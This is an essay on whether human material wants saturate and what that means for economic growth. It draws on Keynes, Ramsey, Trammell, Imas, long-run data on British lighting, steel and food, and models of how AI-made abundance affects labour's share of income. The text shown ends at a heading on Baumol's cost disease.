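# Do human material wants saturate, and what happens to growth when they do

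## What it means for wants to be saturated

Economists usually assume that people always want more. The contrary idea, that material wants run out once people are rich enough, is an old one. Its best-known statement is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes wrote at the start of the Great Depression but looked beyond it. He argued that compounding capital and technical knowledge would, within a hundred years, raise the standard of life in "progressive countries" to between four and eight times its 1930 level. If there were no major wars or rapid population growth, he argued, humanity would by then have solved the "economic problem", his name for the struggle for subsistence, or come within sight of solving it.

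Keynes's argument depends on dividing needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Keynes granted that relative needs may have no limit, since the standard to beat rises with everyone's income. But he thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that "we prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic ..." This is a weaker condition than having no use for more. Someone who would happily accept a second winter coat, but would not give up a Saturday to earn it, already meets this condition.

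The essay's most famous number is the fifteen-hour week. Keynes thought the habit of work ran so deep that most people would be miserable with none, so he suggested sharing out whatever work remained in three-hour shifts to keep them content. The figure was not an estimate of how much labour a rich economy would need. Working hours have fallen since 1930 but remain far above fifteen a week.

### Satiation, and utility that never quite gets there

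Utility is a number that represents how well a person's circumstances meet their wants. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of a good, or from one more dollar of income. Satiation is the point at which marginal utility reaches zero, so more of a good, or of consumption as a whole, adds nothing. Saturation of demand refers to purchases instead, and means that the quantity people buy stops rising even when they grow richer or the price falls. A household that owns one dishwasher and would not buy another at half the price has a saturated demand for dishwashers.

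Two years before Keynes's essay, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey set out the logical possibilities in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). As a country accumulates capital, its rate of enjoyment may at some point stop rising, because further capital yields no more income or leisure, or because people have reached the highest enjoyment conceivable and have no use for more of either. Otherwise, the rate of enjoyment keeps rising forever, either without limit or towards a finite level that it never reaches.

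The table below gives an invented formula for each of these shapes: a peak (economists call it a bliss point), a ceiling, and a rise that slows but has no limit. In the formulas, c is yearly consumption and u is utility. The units of utility are arbitrary, so only the changes down each column are meaningful.

| c | Bliss point: u = 49 − (8 − c)² | Ceiling: u = 100 − 100/c | No limit: u = 10 log₂ c |
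|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 33 | 75 | 20 |
| 8 | 49 | 87.5 | 30 |
| 16 | −15 | 93.8 | 40 |

Only the bliss-point column reaches satiation, at c = 8. Consuming more than that lowers utility, but people can usually leave the excess unconsumed, so someone with these preferences would stop at 8. In the ceiling column, every additional unit raises utility, but utility never reaches 100. In the no-limit column, each doubling of consumption adds another 10, without limit. The ceiling and no-limit formulas give nearly the same utility at c = 1,000, 99.9 and 99.7. At c = 1,000,000, the ceiling formula has risen by a tenth of a point, while the no-limit formula has reached 199.

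The two formulas differ in how quickly marginal utility falls. Doubling consumption cuts marginal utility to a quarter in the ceiling column and to a half in the no-limit column. Economists measure this with the elasticity of marginal utility, η, which is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. It is 2 for the ceiling formula and 1 for the no-limit formula. When η is constant, utility has a ceiling if η is greater than 1 and no ceiling otherwise. So whether growth can keep adding much to people's lives depends partly on the value of η, which researchers have to estimate.

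A utility ceiling also depends on which goods exist. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. More horses raise utility there, but only towards an upper bound. Trammell's intuition is that a middle-class person in a rich country today has higher utility than any number of horses could provide in that society. The utility ceiling is therefore the highest utility that any budget could buy with the goods available at a given time, and an invention can raise it.

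The ceiling consumer and the no-limit consumer look the same in a shop, because both prefer more to less and spend whatever they have. They behave differently when goods compete with something else, such as an hour of rest. Suppose both consume 16 units, another hour of work would buy one more, and each values an hour's rest at 0.5. The seventeenth unit is worth about 0.37 to the ceiling consumer, who stops working, and about 0.87 to the no-limit consumer, who works the extra hour. The ceiling consumer is not satiated and would accept the seventeenth unit as a gift, but their purchases have stopped growing. This is the position Keynes described, and it is much more plausible than a literal bliss point.

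The standard assumption in economic theory, non-satiation, rules out only the bliss point, a set of purchases that the person would not want to change. It holds that for any set of purchases, the person would prefer some slightly different set. Theorists find this assumption useful because it implies that people spend their whole budget. If some people left money unspent, the total value of demand would be less than the value of the goods on sale, and the usual proofs that a market economy can balance supply and demand would need changes. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), which models an economy where some goods have become very cheap to reproduce, treats these complications as long familiar and traces the literature back to the 1950s.

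### Happiness, purchases and growth

Writers on saturation often conflate the claims that extra income stops making people happier, that people stop buying more, and that the economy stops growing. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert did so in *Stumbling on Happiness*, where he wrote that market economies need people with an insatiable hunger for stuff, and that if everyone were content with what they had, "the economy would grind to a halt". The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage on Econlib, answers that people who stop wanting to be rich will work and produce less, and that this is simply a market responding to a greater preference for leisure.

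Gilbert's inference from "no happier" to "buying no more" requires two further premises: that people buy things only for the happiness they bring, and that they predict that happiness correctly. If every household on a street wants the largest car, and each buys a bigger one whenever a neighbour does, spending climbs year after year, but still only one household has the largest car. People there buy more without growing any happier on average. Purchases can also stop rising while life improves. A nurse whose hourly pay doubles might halve her hours, buy exactly what she bought before, and have half her working week back.

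Total output can also grow while every household's consumption holds steady, if the population is growing, firms are building factories, or foreigners are buying more of the country's exports. And growth can be absent even when people want much more than they have. Keynes estimated that in the four thousand years before 1700, the average person's living standard in the civilised centres of the world was never more than about twice as high in one period as in another. He attributed this to a lack of important inventions and a failure to accumulate capital. Those people clearly did not have all they wanted. The depression during which he wrote was a smaller example, with mass unemployment "in a world full of wants", which he estimated cost no more than 7½ percent of national income.

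Statisticians measure growth by what a country produces, regardless of how anyone feels about it. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for such statistics, repeats statisticians' routine advice that GDP is not a direct measure of well-being.

Predictions about what happens when wants are satiated can depend heavily on unstated assumptions. In a 2009 exam question, Caplan asked his doctoral students to assume that Western consumers are "virtually satiated", that they will soon have everything they want, and that labour productivity keeps improving. He then asked what would happen to output, employment, wages and real interest rates. When he posted the question on Econlib (2009), readers disagreed about nearly all of it. One expected output growth to slow to the rate of population growth. Another expected a boom as people hurried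 to fill their last few wants. A third expected output and employment to plunge because no investment would be profitable any longer, and a fourth wrote that it had already happened.

In Caplan's own solution, given in Bet On It's *Answer for Question from My Last Ph.D. Micro Midterm*, rising productivity makes each worker more valuable, so employers bid wages up. Workers close to satiation take the gain as free time, and employment falls. Output still rises slowly but never reaches the satiation level, because people would then stop working. Real interest rates stay positive, since people who expect to be even closer to satiation next year will not put off consumption without a reward.

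The answer is coherent on its own terms and close to what Keynes expected, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that people want more leisure even when they want few more goods, which Marginal Revolution's *Lotus Eater macro* (2009) stated openly and accepted as fair. The second, which several of the readers doubted, is that no new product will create new wants. The third is that the people who do the work are also the ones who are nearly satiated, so that having enough gives them a reason to work less.

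### Where income goes when people do not consume it

The connection between what people buy and how fast an economy grows runs through gross domestic product, or GDP: the market value of the goods, services and structures that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), in *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), describes it as the sum of sales to final users:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

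Here C is consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The equation subtracts imports because the other terms include things made abroad. Economists call the right-hand side final demand. It excludes intermediate demand, meaning purchases of inputs for other products, such as the tyres a carmaker buys. The price of the finished car already includes the tyres, so adding them separately would count them twice.

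Whether a purchase is consumption or investment depends largely on the buyer. A van is consumption if a family buys it and investment if a plumbing firm does, because the firm will use it for years to produce something else. New houses count as investment even when families buy them. Since 2013, American statisticians have also counted business spending on research and development as investment. Buying shares does not count as investment, since it only moves an existing asset from one owner to another.

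Consumers are only one of the groups whose purchases can make GDP grow. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that American GDP, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in that quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the previous one. Investment, consumer spending and government spending all rose, and a fall in exports offset part of the gain. Growth sped up mainly because of investment and government spending.

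Every sale is also somebody's income, so the same total measures what people earn. They can consume their income, pay it in tax or save it. Write T for taxes minus government benefits and S for private saving, and set C + S + T equal to the formula for GDP. Consumption cancels, which leaves:

S = I + (G − T) + (X − M)

Private saving, the income left after tax and consumption, must equal the sum of domestic investment, the government's deficit and the trade surplus. If we leave aside income that crosses borders, the trade surplus amounts to lending to foreigners. Loans between households do not add to total saving, because the borrower's spending offsets the lender's saving.

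None of this guarantees that somebody will want to borrow, because savers can hold their savings as cash, according to the United Nations text. Suppose an economy can produce 100, with households consuming 80 and firms investing 20. Then households decide that 70 is enough. If firms raise their investment to 30, output stays at 100 and the country builds more capital. Output also stays at 100 if the government or foreigners borrow the spare 10 and spend it on the country's products. Otherwise, goods worth 10 go unsold. Statisticians count unsold stock as investment in inventories, so saving and investment still match that year. But firms will not go on making what they cannot sell. They cut production to 90, and incomes fall to 90. Households that still consume 70 now save 20, which is no more than they saved before and exactly what firms wanted to invest. GDP would also be 90 if people had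 chosen to work less, as in Caplan's answer, but then the missing 10 would be leisure rather than the waste that results when firms lay off people who wanted the work.

The better outcome is that firms invest the extra 10, but firms normally build capacity because they expect to sell what it makes, and these households have settled on 70. Keynes joked about people who accumulate without ever meaning to consume, using a tailor from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*. The tailor comes to collect a debt of £2,000 but, as in every previous year, happily agrees to wait another year because the debt will then double. If everyone behaved like him, the economy could go on investing indefinitely.

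AI could multiply what an economy can produce while leaving people's wants roughly unchanged. If machines can make far more than people want, it is unclear what the extra capacity would be used for.

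## How demand for a single good levels off

If material wants can be satisfied in general, wants for particular goods should be satisfied first, and food is the oldest example. In 1857 the Saxon statistician Ernst Engel studied the budgets of Belgian working families and found that poorer families spent a larger share of their budgets on food. Economists call this Engel's law. An Engel curve shows how a household's spending on one good varies with its income.

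The law also holds across countries. Nigerian households spent about 57 percent of their budgets on food in 2019, according to Nigeria's statistics bureau. China's bureau put the share there at about 30 percent in 2024, including tobacco and alcohol. In the United States it was about 13 percent in 2023, including restaurant meals.

Spending on a good can keep rising while its share of income falls, so a falling share does not mean that demand is saturated. For example, a household might earn 20,000, spend 10,000 of it on food, and raise its food spending by half each time its income doubles. It would spend 15,000 on food at an income of 40,000, and 22,500 at an income of 80,000. The share would drop from 50 percent to 28 percent and continue towards zero as income grows, but the spending would never stop rising. Demand is saturated only when the amount bought stops rising, and to check this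 it helps to count the good itself instead of the money spent on it.

### Artificial light

Light suits this kind of counting because economists can measure the output of a candle and an electric bulb in the same unit, the lumen, which is a rate of light output. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a sixty-watt filament bulb about 700. A lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour.

Nordhaus traced the price of light back to Babylonian times and earlier in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives some of his estimates. People in the Paleolithic had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. By 1800 the same amount took about five hours of work, and by 1992 it took less than a second. Much of this drop came from more efficient lamps. A spermaceti candle gave 0.1 lumens per watt, the electric bulb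 of 1883 gave 2.6, and the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 68.

Some writers on AI and growth use this history as proof that wants are finite. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas writes that the real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, that people "of course" did not consume 40,000 times more light, and that demand for it is therefore finite. Imas credits the example to Luis Garicano.

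The British record allows a check. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, combined fuel prices, fuel consumption and lamp efficiency to estimate the price of light and how much Britons used at home, at work and in the street. The first three columns below are theirs, in pounds of the year 2000. The other two come from multiplying price by use and comparing the result with their figures for income per person.

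| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending on light per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1711 | £15,000 | 1,200 | £18 | 1.2% |
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

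Between 1800 and 2000, the price fell about 3,200-fold and use per person rose about 12,000-fold. Use grew by more than the price fell partly because incomes rose almost tenfold. Total British use, which also reflects population growth, rose about 40,000-fold, the same increase that Imas rules out. His 40,000-fold fall in price is about right if the price is measured in hours of work, but the inflation-adjusted money price fell far less.

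In 1800 the average Briton used the equivalent of one wax candle for about a quarter of an hour a night. By 2000 it was two sixty-watt bulbs burning day and night. (Fouquet and Pearson's own illustration, a 100-watt bulb lit for four hours a day, is several times too low for the lumens they report.)

The exact multiple is uncertain. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), put the rise in use per person at 6,500 times. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*, which uses data Fouquet published in 2014, puts it nearer 2,000 by 2010. On any of these estimates, people used vastly more light before their demand slowed.

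Growth in lighting use did slow, though. Use per person rose about 12-fold in the first half of the nineteenth century, 20-fold in the second half, 12-fold in the first half of the twentieth and only fourfold in the second, even though the price fell sevenfold and incomes tripled in those last fifty years. According to Fouquet and Pearson, lighting use was fairly flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century and then began to rise again.

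They also estimated the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. When the price of a good falls, people spend more on it in total if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The elasticity peaked at about 1.7 in the 1860s and was about 0.5 in the middle of the twentieth century. The spending column shows the same pattern, rising sevenfold during the nineteenth century and halving during the twentieth. The response to income changed even more. Around 1890, a 10 percent rise in income went with a rise of about 33 percent in the use of light, but by 2000 it went with a rise of only 3 percent. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, describes this as an inverse U that energy services in general have tended to follow, with demand responding most strongly to income when a country is neither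 poor nor rich.

The elasticities are less reliable than they look in the table. Each year's figure is an average over the fifty-year windows that contain that year, so the figure for 1950, for example, draws on data from 1900 to 2000. Fouquet and Pearson also left out the large negative income elasticities that the method produced for windows around 1850 to 1870, which they could not explain.

A plateau in consumption does not prove that people have all they want. From 1711 to 1800, the price of light in Britain nearly halved, but use per person did not rise. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light at that level only relieved the darkness enough for chores. Once gas and kerosene made light plentiful, people could work, study and meet friends after sunset, and they wanted much more light to do so.

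The price of light in Britain seems to have changed little since 2000, so recent British demand is a poor test of whether something similar could happen again. The price was £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which is close to the table's figure for 2000, though the two series may not match exactly. The spread of LEDs in American homes is a better test. *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization* (Lee, Donnelly and Phillips, 2024), a survey for the US Department of Energy, found that LEDs went from 8 percent of installed lighting in 2015 to about 48 percent in 2020. Over the same five years, the electricity used to light homes fell by nearly half, according to Electrical Contractor's *Lighting Revolution in Two Graphs*. If households had taken the whole gain in efficiency as extra light, their electricity use would not have fallen. This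 is good evidence that demand for light did not surge, but weaker evidence that it stayed flat, because the survey took its hours of use from a 2012 study and would have missed people leaving lamps on for longer as they became cheaper to run.

### Steel, food, travel and floor space

Demand for steel is harder to interpret than demand for light because people want the bridges, cars and washing machines made of steel, not the steel itself. These products last for decades, so researchers estimate the stock in use, which is all the steel a country has made or imported, minus what it has exported, scrapped or lost. Müller, Wang and colleagues found in *Exploring the engine of anthropogenic iron cycles* that the American stock levelled off at 11 to 12 tonnes per person around 1980. Müller, Wang and Duval found in *Patterns of iron use in societal evolution* that stocks had levelled off at 8 to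 12 tonnes per person in the United States, France and Britain, but not yet in Japan, Canada or Australia.

The widest survey, *Steel All Over the World* by Pauliuk, Wang and Müller, covers about 200 countries up to 2008. It estimates that the steel in use levels off at 13 ± 2 tonnes per person. Construction accounts for about 10 of those tonnes, vehicles for 1.5, machinery for 1.3, and appliances and other products for 0.6. South Korea, Spain and Portugal had less steel per person than this, but their stocks were still growing.

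The estimated height of the plateau depends a good deal on the method. Estimates for Britain run from 8 tonnes in Müller's earlier work to 13.4 in the newer data, as quoted by Conway in *The Best Datapoint of All*. There is also some doubt about the flattening itself. When Pauliuk and colleagues assume that buildings and machines last for a fixed average time, estimated stocks in about a dozen rich countries flatten out or shrink. When they work instead from the amount of scrap that steelmakers consumed, fewer countries show a plateau, because several rich countries have recycled less since about 1980 than those lifetimes imply. The missing steel may still be in use, may be lying in disused pipes and old foundations, or may have gone abroad in second-hand cars.

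Even when the stock of steel stops growing, worn-out steel has to be replaced. With the lifetimes that Pauliuk and colleagues assume, from 15 years for appliances to 75 for buildings, maintaining a stock of 13 tonnes per person takes roughly 290 kilograms per person a year. American steel use was 262 kilograms per person in 2025, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), which is about what a country that mostly replaces its steel would need. Between 2021 and 2025, use per person rose from 75 to 109 kilograms in India and fell from 669 to 562 in China, though a slump in property building makes it hard to say how much of China's decline is due to saturation.

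Britain used only 139 kilograms per person, about half of what replacement would seem to require. This is partly because the figures count steel when a country's factories and builders buy it. When a Briton buys a German car, more than half a tonne of steel enters Britain, but it is counted in Germany's figures. worldsteel publishes a separate measure, "true steel use", that adjusts for this trade. Without such a correction, demand would appear to fall in a country that closed its factories and imported the same goods.

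Calories are the clearest case of physical saturation, since a body can only take in so much. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the American food supply has stayed at roughly 3,700 to 3,900 calories per person per day since about 2000, including food that people throw away. Japan's supply levelled off much lower, at around 2,900, and has since drifted down to about 2,700. So the point at which people stop buying more food depends on habits as well as physical limits.

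Driving has flattened more recently. In *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, Fouquet and Pearson (2005) reported that British passenger travel had nearly quadrupled since 1950, and speculated that demand for light was becoming saturated while demand for travel had begun to grow strongly again. Within a few years researchers were writing about "peak car" in much of the rich world. American traffic, including lorries, fell from about 10,000 miles per person in 2004 to about 9,600 in 2024, although real incomes grew by more than a quarter. Driving takes time, and higher pay does not lengthen the day, so people may have stopped increasing their driving while still wanting more travel. Many people now fly more than they used to.

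Home floor space may not have levelled off. Germans had about 35 square metres each in 1991 and more than 47 by 2021, partly because more of them live alone. In the United States the median new single-family house grew from about 1,500 square feet in 1973 to nearly 2,500 in 2015, then shrank to about 2,200 by 2024. Houses also became much more expensive as they shrank, so buyers may have chosen smaller ones because of the price, not because they had all the space they wanted. Light is better evidence of saturation because its use slowed while it was getting cheaper.

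### Quality, substitutes and the rest of the budget

A flat physical total can hide a lot of change. Americans buy about as many calories as they did twenty years ago, but more than a third of their food spending now goes to meals and snacks away from home, where they pay for cooking and service as well as food. Measuring light in lumens also leaves out some benefits of electric light, such as the absence of smoke and a lower risk of house fires.

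Price statistics can err in the other direction. Conventional price indexes tracked the prices of the things people bought to make light, but largely left out how much more light those things came to produce. Nordhaus calculated that such an index overstates the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. It therefore understates the growth of output and does not capture most of the rise in consumption.

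People may also stop buying more of a material because they have found a substitute. Müller told Scientific American that he suspected substitution had helped to level off American iron use, although his study could not show the cause. A household that replaces a steel garden chair with a plastic one needs less steel but still wants a chair.

Finally, people can spend the money they no longer need for one good on others. Middle-class households in towns spent about 4 percent of their income on light in 1800 and less than 1 percent in the 1990s, according to econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018). For Britain as a whole, the table gives 2 percent in 1900 and 0.2 percent in 2000. If Britons had still spent 2 percent of their income on light in 2000, they would have spent about £340 each instead of £33. The difference left each of them about £300 for other things, including many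 that nobody could have bought in 1900.

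## Where spending goes next: new goods and scarce goods

Money that people no longer need for light or food can go to new goods, as it did when households took up telephones and air travel. It can also go to things that stay scarce however rich a country becomes, such as a house on the beach or an evening with a famous violinist. The effect on growth depends on which they buy, because factories can make more telephones every year, while extra spending on beach houses mostly raises their price.

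### New goods and the utility ceiling

Trammell puts the idea that inventions raise the utility ceiling into a formula in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for that research organisation:

u = N(1 − e^(−x/N))

The marginal utility of a dollar is e^(−x/N), where x is a person's budget, N is the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. It therefore depends on the budget relative to the ceiling.

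| Ceiling N | Budget x | Utility | Marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 50 | 9.9 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 50 | 31.6 | 0.37 |

If a person's budget grows from 10 to 50 while the number of goods, N, stays at 10, their satisfaction ends up almost at its ceiling, and an extra dollar adds less than a fiftieth of what it used to. If inventors also raise N to 50, an extra dollar adds as much satisfaction as it did at the start.

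Utility can keep rising even if invention grows more slowly than spending. Suppose spending, x, and the number of goods, N, both start at 10, and x doubles every 25 years but N only every 50. A century later x is 160 and N is 40. Marginal utility has dropped to 0.02, so people already get nearly all the utility that existing goods can provide. But their utility is 39, almost four times what an unlimited budget could have bought a hundred years earlier. Economists who compared rich and poor people in any single year would find utility levelling off, and could easily but mistakenly conclude that further growth would add little.

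The prospect of new goods may also explain why people with plenty still save. Trammell argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that an extra dollar may be worth little to them today but more once there are better things to buy. He adds that models without new products overstate how much growth will turn people away from consumption.

Economic historians have used new goods to explain changes that otherwise look like satiation. Most Americans worked in agriculture in 1800 and hardly any did in 2000. Greenwood and Uysal (2004), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, attribute much of this decline to new consumer goods, which drew spending away from food. Their explanation does not require a fixed limit on how much people want to eat, as the usual one does. They estimate that welfare grew by at least 1.5 percent a year over those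 two centuries, and perhaps by as much as 10 percent. Compounded, the lower rate gives a 20-fold gain and the higher one almost 200 million-fold, so the value of new goods remains very uncertain.

New goods often start out as luxuries. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used barcode data linked to company accounts and found that firms selling more to richer households innovate more, and that their products later spread to poorer customers as prices fall (*Transforming Luxuries into Necessities*). But Trammell's formula doesn't include anything that makes N rise, so it leaves open whether markets would invent enough new goods.

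### Work that people value because a human does it

A machine might one day play the violin as well as any person, but it could not give a human performance. Trammell calls goods like this "human-intrinsic", because the human work is part of what the buyer wants. He uses a second formula to show how much of people's spending they could absorb:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods each person consumes, and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human work at most 1, so these people could live very well without any human work.

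People get the most from their budgets when the last dollar they spend on each good adds the same utility. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utilities, which are 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Spending on each good is its price times its quantity. In the table, L stays at 1 because the supply of human work is limited, while K grows.

| K | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Labour share |
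|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Once K is above 1, each doubling of machine-made goods cuts their price by more than half, so spending on them falls. The labour share then rises towards one, provided machines can make everything else, including more machines, without human help. Any utility function with a ceiling on machine-made goods gives the same result. If utility from these goods instead rose logarithmically, with no ceiling, each doubling would exactly halve their price and spending would stay constant.

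Something can account for a large share of spending but a small share of well-being. At K = 10, human work accounts for 99 percent of spending and about 6 percent of utility.

Human work is also a luxury for people with these preferences. When K is 5 and L is 1, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work, because machine-made goods still give more for the money. A person with an average budget spends about half of it on human work, and the very rich spend about five-sixths of theirs.

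In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending in rich countries to move toward what he calls the "relational sector", the part of the economy where human involvement adds value. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, chefs, performers and craftspeople. One of his examples is Starbucks, which had the technology to replace baristas and spent several years automating its cafés. Its managers then decided this was a mistake, and the company is now hiring more baristas per café.

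Imas also points to what rich people buy. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In the estimates he relies on, rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services, and changing prices account for about a quarter.

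In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, some made with AI. They valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

The art experiment is the most direct evidence because it compares human work with AI work. But it measures how much exclusivity adds to the price of a print, so it is weak evidence of what share of their budgets people would spend on human work in general. Much of the other evidence comes from services that machines cannot yet perform well. A family that pays for a nursing home may want human nurses, or may have no machine that could replace them. Even at Starbucks, the chief executive gave some of the credit to ceramic cups and better seats.

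Imas expects the relational sector to remain a substantial part of the economy, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in it today. He does not claim that the labour share will rise, or even hold steady.

### What richer American households buy

The best evidence on whether rising incomes favour human work comes from Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2018). The paper combines spending records from about 92,000 American households with tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how much of each good's price goes to workers' pay, including pay at suppliers. For a restaurant meal, that includes the pay of farm workers and lorry drivers as well as cooks.

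Richer households bought more labour-intensive goods and services, with a labour share 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. Hubmer (2023), in *Supplement to “The Race Between Preferences and Technology”*, gives figures for each sector. Workers received about 79 percent of the value of education and 75 percent of the value of health care, but only 17 percent of the value of housing. When a household's total spending rose by 10 percent, its spending rose by about 14 percent on education and 20 percent on arts and recreation, but by only about 5 percent on housing.

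Some of this reflects differences in taste. When Hubmer compared households with similar education and occupations, the link between income and labour-intensive spending weakened by about a fifth. The link remained whichever broad sector he left out.

Yet the American labour share fell. In Hubmer's model, rising incomes alone would have raised it by 7.7 percentage points between 1950 and 2007. But firms replaced workers with cheaper machines, which lowered it by 11.6 points, and consumers switched to goods that machines had made cheaper, which lowered it by another 1.1 points. The net fall in the model is 5 points, compared with 6.6 in the data.

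A simpler calculation without the model gives a similar picture for 1982 to 2012. Spending moved towards labour-intensive goods, which added 2.1 points to the labour share. But declines in the labour share within individual goods took off 9.9 points, for a total fall of 7.8.

Other research suggests that income substantially affects demand for workers. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* attributes 26 percent of the increase in high-skill workers' share of hours worked in the United States between 1980 and 2016, and 51 percent of the increase in low-skill workers' share, to changes in household incomes.

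Neither study can distinguish customers who prefer to be served by a human from those who want a service that only humans can currently provide. If machines learned to teach and nurse well, richer households might spend just as much on education and health care without much of the money reaching teachers and nurses.

### Why human work might still lose its share

Trammell wrote the formula in which the labour share rises to one, but he thinks the share will probably fall towards zero in the long run. He does not conclude that wages must fall, because a small share of a vast income could exceed today's pay.

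One of his reasons is that human work would have to compete with everything else that stays scarce, including natural beaches, minerals, historical artefacts, reserved road lanes, and flight paths for private jets. Patents can keep a product scarce too. Neither these goods nor human performance dominates the economy today. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6 percent. People may also keep spending on weapons or lawsuits because they need to outspend a rival, and a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy lives as possible may never run out of uses for money.

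Time is scarce as well. A human performance takes up an evening that its audience could have spent on something else, so people may turn it down even when it is free. Trammell adapts his formula to this case:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. An hour spent on the human good is worth 1, and an hour spent on the machine-made one is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). If K and N are both 1, the machine-made hour is worth 0.63, and people spend all their time on the human good. If K is 1 and N is 2, it is worth 1.26, and they spend none on the human good. Real people would surely mix the two, but the formula shows why a passenger who prefers a driverless taxi might refuse a free ride with a human driver. Machine-made experiences would have to become much better, not just cheaper,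 to drive out human work in general.

Trammell's most important argument is that people and machines can invent substitutes. Forethought reports that Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today. No rival could sell the original, and the company could choose how much of it to make, so it was in a stronger position than unorganised workers would be. Its share still fell because companies brought out a widening range of other sodas. If other companies had offered only more and more 7Up, drinkers would have tired of it and original Coca-Cola would have gained share.

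Trammell makes the same argument on a larger scale by imagining a group of economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They expect herders to get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until people have enough of all three. A song will still need a singer, so they predict that songs will eventually take up nearly all spending. A thousand years of growth later, people still spend almost nothing on songs. His main explanation is that people invented things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

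Putting a rising ceiling into the earlier formula gives:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

When L stays at 1 and K grows from 10 to 50, the labour share rises from 9 to 52 percent if N stays at 10, but falls to 2 percent if N rises to 50.

This argument holds only if invention keeps up fairly closely with production. Suppose again that K doubles every 25 years and N every 50, both starting from 10. The labour share is then 11 percent after a century, 63 percent after 150 years and nearly 100 percent after 200. So the Mongolian economists could still be right if finding new goods becomes much harder than making more of the old ones. Trammell doubts that it will, because advanced machines could invent goods as well as manufacture them.

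New goods do not always reduce labour's share of income. In *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, Struck and Velic (2019) use a model in which demand keeps moving to more sophisticated goods to explain why workers still receive a substantial share of income after centuries of automation. Trammell's forecast therefore depends on machines, not people, doing most of the work of making future new goods.

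Imas answers that he and Trammell are asking different questions. Trammell asks where the labour share ends up in the very long run, while Imas asks which sectors gain spending and jobs as AI makes commodities cheap. Imas also reads the decline of craft work differently. He argues that most households in the industrial age were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt, so their choices do not show what people would buy once shirts cost almost nothing.

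In the comments on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performance since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people then, but the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. He compared using billionaires' purchases to predict future spending to using a rich medieval Englishman's purchases to predict the budget of an American on $40,000 a year, since the Englishman could not buy most of what the American wants.

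Trammell has the stronger argument about method, because comparing rich and poor people in one year cannot reveal demand for goods that do not yet exist. But performers are a small part of what Imas means by relational work. Modern economies employ many nurses and teachers, and we cannot tell from history whether people would still choose them over machines that did the job equally well.

### Baumol's cost disease

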